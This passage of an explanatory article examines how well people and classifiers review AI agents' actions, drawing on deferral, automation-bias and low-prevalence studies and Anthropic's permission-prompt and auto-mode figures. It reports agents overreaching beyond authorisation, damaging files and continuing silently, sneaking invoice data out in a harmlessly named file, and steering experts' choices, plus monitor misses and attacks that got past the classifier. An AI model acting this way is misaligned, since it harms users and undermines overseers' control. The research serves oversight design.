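The doctors may have lost skill, but three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose much of it. They may instead have got used to the AI's prompts and searched less actively without them, which would be easier to reverse. The study was also observational, and other things changed. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it three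 months earlier. If lost skill were the only cause, the AI should have made up for more of the decline, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients probably contributed.

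## Does telling reviewers that the AI was unsure help them?

In most studies of automation bias, people see advice that carries no warning. A confidence gate instead sends reviewers only the cases where the agent reported doubt. Knowing this might make reviewers check more carefully, or it might distort their judgement in a new way. The few experiments on deferral had mixed results. People were slightly better at spotting animals in photographs after reading that an AI had deferred to them, but clinicians who read a similar message missed more of the treatments their patients needed.

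### Telling people that the AI deferred

In the wildlife experiment, Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had deferred on all of them, though participants didn't know this. The researchers picked the photographs so that the model's best guess was right for half. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages.

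| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages in the paper.) Telling people only that the AI had deferred gave the best result. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because they took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult, and suggest measuring response times to check.

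Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. When a wrong prediction appeared alone, 41.9% of answers were right, compared with 50.6% on the same photographs under the other messages, a drop of 8.7 points. Right predictions raised accuracy by only 5.1 points over no message. At those rates, showing a prediction alone improves accuracy only if fewer than about 37% of the predictions in the queue are wrong.

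Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same test, and both did better when they knew about the deferral, but the combination of messages affected them somewhat differently.

### People and models struggle with the same cases

Wrong predictions hurt people's accuracy more than right ones helped it, because people and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing the prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and on 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. They already tended to agree with the model on the photographs it got right, so its prediction had less room to help. They were unsure about the ones it got wrong, and people followed the model more when they were unsure. Seeing the prediction raised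 agreement with it by 11.6 points when people had low confidence in their own answers, and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence.

Reviewers may also struggle with the cases an AI is unsure about, which is a serious problem for any gate, whatever its screen shows. The volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti photographs were individually right about 96% of the time, but a designer who assumed the same accuracy for the deferred photographs would have greatly overestimated it. Some of the drop comes from using different people and from choosing photographs so that the model failed on half. In the refund shop, a blurred photo or an ambiguous policy that makes the agent unsure will probably make the employee unsure too.

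When a case is hard for both the agent and the reviewer, it helps if the reviewer has information the agent lacks. For example, an agent may be unable to tell from an order record whether an employee promised the customer an extension. A reviewer who can phone that employee doesn't have to guess. In such cases, access to more evidence may help the reviewer more than a better-worded warning.

### When the AI withholds part of its advice

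In 2025, Jabbour and colleagues tested deferral on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. As in their 2023 experiment, each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided which of the same three possible causes to treat. A patient could have several of these causes or none.

Clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one randomly chosen group saw the AI's prediction for every condition. The other group did not see the predictions most likely to mislead, and in their place saw a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Clinicians in this group first had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or, in a few instances, was right but withheld.

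| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments. The increase in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed, although it wouldn't obviously increase only one kind of error.

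Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean that. Or the predictions that remained on the screen may have drawn their attention to those conditions and away from the withheld one. Clinicians did rate the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, so they seem to have taken the message as a warning, but it didn't lead them to the missing treatments.

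The second explanation could account for the difference from the wildlife experiment, where the AI deferred on the whole photograph, so there were no other predictions to distract people. An agent's approval screen may be more like the clinicians'. If it lists the customer's identity and the order number as confirmed but gives no verdict on the damage photo, the reviewer might check the two confirmed items and assume the photo is fine.

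The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by comparing them with the known diagnoses, not by using the model's confidence. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real system would have no known diagnoses to check against, so it would show some wrong predictions made with high confidence and withhold more of the right ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people react to a deferral, but it probably overstates the overall result that a confidence-based system would achieve.

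Experience with decision-support tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their experience with the tools may not explain it.

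### Showing how unsure the AI was

A screen can also show the agent's reported confidence. This helped the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, who could feel when they had trusted the aid wrongly. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effect of misleading confidence by giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that half were right.

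On eight puzzles, the AI's suggestion was labelled high confidence if it was right and low confidence if it was wrong. Accuracy on these rose by 20 percentage points between people's first and final answers. On seven others the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label "calibrated", but these labels also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so the experiment tests discrimination at least as much as calibration. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

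Low confidence made people more likely to reject good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI suggested the right one, they kept their own answer more often than not if the AI's confidence was low, and switched more often than not if it was high. In the earlier payment example, 80% of the escalated payments are right, but the agent was unsure about all of them, so showing its doubt could lead reviewers to reject many good payments. That mistake is tolerable if rejecting a good payment costs 20 and approving a wrong one costs 200, but less so if the payment is for a patient's urgent prescription.

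A score just below the threshold may reassure reviewers when it should make them cautious. With a threshold of 0.95, an action at 0.90 goes to a person, who may well read "90%" as high confidence. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, participants gave up right answers for wrong suggestions more readily when the suggestions were labeled high-confidence. Reviewers could instead be told that one in ten actions with this score is wrong and that the company's limit is one in twenty. That seems less likely to reassure them, but the experiment didn't test such wording.

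People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence numbers if they find out quickly when they are wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common in a moving display. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. After each of 50 judgements, participants learned whether they had been right.

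| The AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, people at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but by the end they accepted only 19%. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that turns the stated confidence $c$ into the accuracy $v$ that a person expects:

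$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. Each surprise changes both. According to the average fitted values, people who worked with the overconfident AI initially took a stated 60% to mean about 70%. After 50 trials they took it to mean about 32%, which was still too high.

Platt scaling makes the same kind of correction in software, but neither version can improve discrimination. The AI in this experiment discriminated so well that an ideal observer could have told whether an answer was right 97% of the time from the confidence alone. A reviewer whose agent has an AUROC of 0.60 has much less to learn from, and may get feedback months late or not at all. It makes more sense for the company to correct the scores before anyone sees them.

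Some changes are hard to learn even with immediate feedback. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt, compared with under 15% in the other groups. If a model update reverses the meaning of a score, as happened to the token probabilities in Hathidara's study, many reviewers might keep trusting it.

### Should the reviewer see the proposed action?

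In the wildlife experiment, the message that worked best said that the AI was unsure but left out its prediction. An agent's approval prompt normally shows both the uncertainty and the proposed action, and it often has to show the action. An employee can decide whether a customer should get a refund without knowing what the agent proposed, but a reviewer has to read a database command to judge whether it is safe.

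If reviewers must see the agent's proposed action, they should probably also see that the agent was unsure. On photographs where the AI's prediction was wrong, people who saw both the prediction and a message that the AI was unsure were right about half the time, roughly as often as people who saw no message. Only showing the prediction alone pushed accuracy below chance. A prompt that shows the agent's command and its argument for running it, but not its uncertainty, is closest to that prediction-only message, the worst of the four.

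When reviewers can decide without the proposal, they can be asked for their own answer before they see it. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. People who searched each image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks immediately, and they raised no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to use the marks, few did. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* likewise concludes from earlier research that people rely too much on such marks mainly when they appear with the image.

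People who answer first can still be misled by bad advice. Fregosi and colleagues' participants always answered first, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one, as did doctors in the studies that Goddard reviewed. Answering first also takes longer. If it made each of the 1,000 reviews in the payment example cost 50% more, the total cost would rise by 5,000. The reviewer would have to stop at least 25 more of the 200 wrong payments to cover that.

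The software can then compare the two answers and ask for a closer look when they differ. But agreement is weak evidence if the agent and the reviewer find the same cases hard. Suppose 80% of the escalated actions are right, and reviewers do as well as the people who judged the Serengeti photographs without seeing the prediction. An action that matches the reviewer's own answer then has about an 84% chance of being right, only slightly better than the 80% before the review.

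For a command, the reviewer could first read the user's request and state what should change, such as which customer records. The screen would then show the command and the records it would alter. This principle comes from image search and may not work as well for commands, but it at least gives the reviewer something to compare with the agent's proposal.

A general warning that the AI makes mistakes is easier to give, but it has to be forceful. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained people without medical backgrounds to find cancers in mammograms that a computer aid had marked. Telling them that the marks could cause them to miss a cancer made no difference. A stronger warning, with an explicit instruction to ignore the marks, reduced both missed cancers and false alarms when the marks were wrong, and people still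 benefited when the marks were right. But when only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers.

### What silence teaches

Staff may miss problems in actions that the agent doesn't escalate, just as the medical students missed dangerous drugs when the prescribing software gave no warning. Kunar and Watson describe an earlier experiment in which people using software whose marks were wrong or absent missed more cancers than people who had never had the software. In the refund shop, the accountant who reconciles the month's payments may miss bad refunds by skipping the ones that the agent didn't escalate.

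Withholding advice on some decisions can also change how people respond to the advice an AI does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group received AI advice every time. The other group received none on two of the decisions. The researchers told this second group that the AI advised only when its input was likely to help, but they had chosen those two decisions at random. No participant learned whether any answer was right.

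Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions. Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, the control group, whose AI had always advised, accepted 38.2% of this advice, while those whose AI had sometimes stayed silent accepted 53.3%. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. The control group had also received two recommendations to switch to an equally good option, which may have irritated people who were confident in their choice.

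Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect on self-rated experts mainly to less mental effort, since the experts had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views. All the advice in the experiment was good, so accepting more of it was an improvement. A confidence gate saves effort in the same way, but it shows people the agent's worst proposals. If an experienced reviewer becomes more receptive because the agent seldom interrupts, the catch rate could fall.

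### When few of the cases are wrong

The share of wrong actions in the queue also affects how well people catch them. People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives figures from the first study of the effect in visual search, by Wolfe and colleagues. When the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

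Experts at work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The settings differed in other ways too, but one would expect radiologists to take more care with apparently real patients than in a laboratory.

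People seem to miss rare problems mainly because they want more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect is probably too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on lapses of attention.

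Feedback after every decision makes the shift larger, presumably because people are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find. Most reviewers of agents' actions get no such feedback, so their catch rate may fall less than these laboratory results suggest. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories can even shift the other way and start putting items in the rare category that don't belong there.

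This may explain an experiment that seems to contradict the low-prevalence effect. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images, on which a model had deferred, as smooth or non-smooth. Participants, who got no feedback, recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They did worse on whichever type was more common. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch wrongly to the other answer, perhaps because they expected a more even mix.

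A reviewer who has approved 20 payments in a row might similarly doubt the next good one. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed. For a payment queue, that could mean stating the expected share of errors, although reviewers might check less carefully if the figure is very low.

A gate with good discrimination concentrates errors in the review queue, which partly protects against the low-prevalence effect. Reviewing every payment in the earlier example would remove that protection, so the reviewer would probably catch fewer than the assumed 60% of errors. The drop may be modest, though, because Caruso and colleagues found smaller shifts for smaller changes in prevalence, and most of the laboratory comparisons start from 50% prevalence.

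Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at and making them wait before they could answer. Adding extra targets worked better. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, and showing people where it was after they answered, improved detection in the original 250 with almost no false alarms.

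A company could do the same with seeded errors, which are actions it knows to be wrong and adds to the queue but prevents from taking effect. At Becker and colleagues' rate, these would add a fifth to the reviewer's workload. They would also have to resemble the real errors. When participants had to look for both Ts and Os, extra Ts mainly helped them find Ts, so seeding the queue with forged receipts may do little to help a reviewer notice a duplicate refund.

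## How well do people check the actions agents ask them to approve?

In 2026, Anthropic planted a known error in coding sessions to measure how well people review an agent's actions, and about six in seven reviewers approved it. The agent was Claude Code, which in its manual mode prompts the programmer to approve or reject each command or file change before it makes it. These prompts don't depend on the agent's confidence, but reviewing them is much the same task as reviewing an escalated action.

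### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about how they responded to permission prompts.

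Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. A separate classifier, which screens commands in Claude Code's "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the earlier payment example, a review that caught 5% of wrong payments would barely repay its cost even if every payment in the queue were wrong.

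Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had less at stake than ordinary users, because they were working on someone else's code and faced no consequences for approving a mistake. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones, whereas errors would be much more common in the queue from a gate that was good at telling correct actions from mistaken ones.

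On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a command that wipes a disk is easier to spot than a refund that breaks an obscure rule. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular company's reviewers, who could do better or worse. But even reviewers who caught three times as many wrong actions would still approve most of the ones they saw.

### Approval as a habit

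In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. Like doctors' override rates, the approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The falling catch rate within sessions is better evidence of fatigue.

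Users reject plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts, much more often, at a rate of 39%. Anthropic interprets this as closer scrutiny. That is probably right, but plans also give people more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a plan because it is too elaborate, but few people have an opinion about a command that lists the files in a folder.

Some users turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Users also seem to hand over more as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a report by Anthropic, found that automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. If a company sets a very cautious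 threshold, its staff may therefore switch the gate off.

The same report also covers when agents stop on their own. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) recounts that Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice, and next most often to gather diagnostic information. Anthropic cautioned that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 73% had some form of human involvement, but a person didn't necessarily approve each one. An agent's own stops can't replace a gate, because asking which of two designs the user prefers doesn't warn them that the agent may be wrong, and an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to stop.

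Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show that auto mode more than halves the risk. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in either mode, and the safety systems flag all of the harmful ones. If they flag 160 manual sessions and 400 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.5% even though the modes are equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

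### A classifier in place of the reviewer

The classifier in auto mode is a language model that checks an action against the user's instructions and a list of forbidden kinds of action, such as destroying data or sending it outside the organisation. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

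It works in two stages. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, an early version of the first stage would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also released some dangerous actions, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate for the full system could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

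In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the command as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without giving it permission to overwrite the change's history. The person who made the request knows what it was meant to cover, so a human reviewer should have an advantage here.

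In the 1,053-tester study, the human check added little on the kind of commands tested. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

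The classifier alone would have stopped 937 commands, and the classifier and testers together would have stopped 943. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, so people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, as people and the model did with the wildlife photographs.

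Two outside firms also tested auto mode against simulated attacks. One, which was working with Anthropic to improve it, found attacks that got through, though fewer did after Anthropic made changes. The other was commissioned to run its tests and found no attacks that succeeded. These results are useful evidence about deliberate attacks, but they don't measure how often the classifier misses an agent's ordinary mistakes.

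Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The human catch rate of 13.6% came from testers who were clicking through prompts in the middle of other work. Someone who sets aside time to read one database change may do much better, though the experiment didn't test that kind of review.

### Checking finished work

People who review finished work have more time and more evidence, yet they miss many errors too. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, and two visibly failed the supplied checks. The other two had a silent defect, meaning they passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality.

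Reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Few of these misses came from skipping the review. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. But only 35 cases produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant didn't see what it meant. For example, one function was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. The result looked fine when tested with a cancelled charge, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

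Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes and heart rates. Neither measure reliably separated the defects people fixed from those they missed, but time spent on the task did. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the fix itself. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

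A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference may be exaggerated.

Better displays of the agent's work can make people faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants saw a running log of the agent's steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

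The final study tested a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An orderly list of steps can make an answer look well founded even if one of the steps is wrong.

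Some users don't notice harm even after it has happened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Where the reports made it clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% still didn't know. The agent usually carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 40% of the damage couldn't be fully reversed. People who never notice any damage rarely report it, so the true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher than 8%. These reports don't measure how often people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them, because the agents may have acted without asking.

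### Following the agent's lean

Agents also escalate decisions that have no single right answer, where a reviewer can defer to the agent without making a mistake. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an October 2026 Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, measured this deference among 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect from data. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

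The analysis involved four choices between defensible options, such as whether to measure farms' success by yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option and was instructed to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one.

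The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, adds that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. A fifth coin flip set the agent's lean on the final recommendation. That lean had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the agent's leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

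When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may not have realised how much it had influenced them. Similarly, The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents' valuations followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students' did, although the estate agents largely denied that it had affected them. But the analysts may simply have found the arguments convincing, since someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally give the argument as the reason, not the person or program it came from.

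Both options were reasonable, so the 86% doesn't measure how often reviewers failed. An analyst who followed the agent made no error, and one with no strong preference saved time. The agent also helped analysts avoid mistakes. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. Analysts who accept a defensible choice might still reject a wrong one, but the experiment didn't test this.

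If the refund agent escalates a request because the policy is ambiguous, the company wants an employee's judgement. An employee who just goes along with the agent adds little judgement, and the company could mistake the recorded agreement for evidence that the agent was right. The same lean in the agent's choices would also affect every case. When Herdağdelen and colleagues gave their agent no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

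The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which most agents don't do as consistently. The analysts worked on only one task, and they knew the statistical methods but not the field. An employee who has decided refund cases for years may hold firmer views.

### Does reviewing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of today's agents weakens users' ability to oversee them. Users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and approving its work replaces the practice users need to maintain their own skills. The paper extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to AI agents.

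They also describe a feedback loop that could arise without any developer wanting less scrutiny. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers who read such summaries check less and approve more, which strengthens the same training signal.

The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fits part of this argument, but a reviewer who is tired after 50 prompts may recover after a break. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker, because Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on people's own accounts and on research into other work, such as writing essays with a language model. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission to act. Dissanayake and colleagues'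 study gives this reply some support, since people who were better at Python were better at fixing silent defects, but people with more experience of AI agents were not.

The strongest argument for automated checks is that people don't have time to read everything. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Agents also lose time waiting for people, which accounts for 80% of delays in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

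Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and want companies to save people's attention for the rest. The disagreement is over whether a classifier should also make the decisions that require judgement, such as whether a user's request covers a particular deletion. The classifier's misses suggest that it is weakest at this kind of decision. But the people in Anthropic's experiment were poor at spotting even obvious danger, so keeping a person in the process won't solve the problem unless the person's task changes.

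### Which changes help?

The simplest change is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. The falling catch rate within sessions and the high rejection rate for plans both suggest this would help, but neither comes from an experiment that gave people the same work in small and large pieces. Even early in a session, testers stopped only 17% of the dangerous commands, so fewer prompts alone wouldn't be enough.

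Larger decisions can also hide details. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the gap is only weak evidence that the display made the difference. Some actions also can't wait for a batch. A payment, for example, has to be reviewed before the money leaves.

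The evidence is better for showing people what an action will do. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a screen that spelled out the consequences raised the share of unsafe requests people stopped from 45% to 75.8%. In one case, an agent was allowed to send an auditor summary totals but not the invoices behind them. It asked to send a harmlessly named file that it had built from the invoices. A prompt that describes only the next step can't reveal where the file's contents came from.

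Most of the gain came from giving people more information. Adding the exact details of the action to the basic prompt raised the share of violations stopped to 56.7%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps raised it to 67.5%. The consequence screen gave the same facts as the log screen but stated the consequence in one sentence. Its improvement over the log screen could be due to chance, though it was also slightly quicker to use. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

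Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, so reviewers had good reason to stay alert. Nobody yet knows whether a consequence screen would keep its advantage after 50 harmless prompts. The screen also has to describe the permission accurately. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examined 30 public reports of a coding agent behaving differently from how its user expected. In 17 of them, a control existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. A user who clicks "don't ask again" should at least see which later commands will run without a prompt.

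A third change is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the agent's, which helped people searching mammograms. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think when they would otherwise accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that users may dislike the systems that best protect them from overreliance.

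None of this research tested whether committing to an answer first helps people check an agent's permission prompts, and Anthropic's trial gives some reason for caution. Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. They hadn't formally recorded an answer, and doing so might have made them firmer. They also had little reason not to switch, because they were choosing between defensible options. For judgement calls, the researchers suggest that the agent could instead give the best argument for each option. This would be easy to try, but they didn't test it.

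The last change is to add a second check that doesn't depend on the agent. Asking the agent to review its own work doesn't qualify, and neither does having a second person read the same summary. Hossain and colleagues built a program that records what the agent does and traces where each file's contents came from, without reading the agent's account. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, letting the program block actions reduced the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%.

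This and the 89% for Anthropic's classifier are the best evidence for any of the four changes, but in each case the people who built the check also tested it. Anthropic's classifier also may not be fully independent of the agent. It doesn't receive the agent's arguments, but it runs on a model from the same company, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

A company could combine these changes by letting the classifier handle obvious danger and asking a person only what the classifier judges badly, which is whether the user wanted the action. The prompt would read "You asked me to clean up this code change. Did you also want me to overwrite its history?" instead of "Allow this command?" The person who made the request can answer that from memory, without understanding the command. No study has tested such a prompt, and it would still fail whenever the classifier missed an action that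 the user should be asked about.

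## How should a confidence-gated system be validated?

A company can try out such a prompt itself. It has to test the rest of its gate anyway, because published error rates and catch rates come from other agents and reviewers. It makes sense to start with the easiest tests. The company can use past cases to check whether the confidence score is useful, and a fresh set of cases to find out how high the threshold has to be. It then needs a trial with real reviewers to measure the catch rate, and regular audits after launch to find out what the gate lets through.

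### Testing the score on past cases

The refund shop first needs cases with known right answers, including some where the agent was confident. It can run the agent on old requests without issuing refunds, and have experienced staff decide each case from the records. The table shows 100 invented cases, with small refunds under $50 and large ones over $200. The last two columns of each row show what would happen if the shop set the threshold at that row's confidence.

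| Stated confidence | Small refunds right | Large refunds right | All right | Passed | Wrong among passed |
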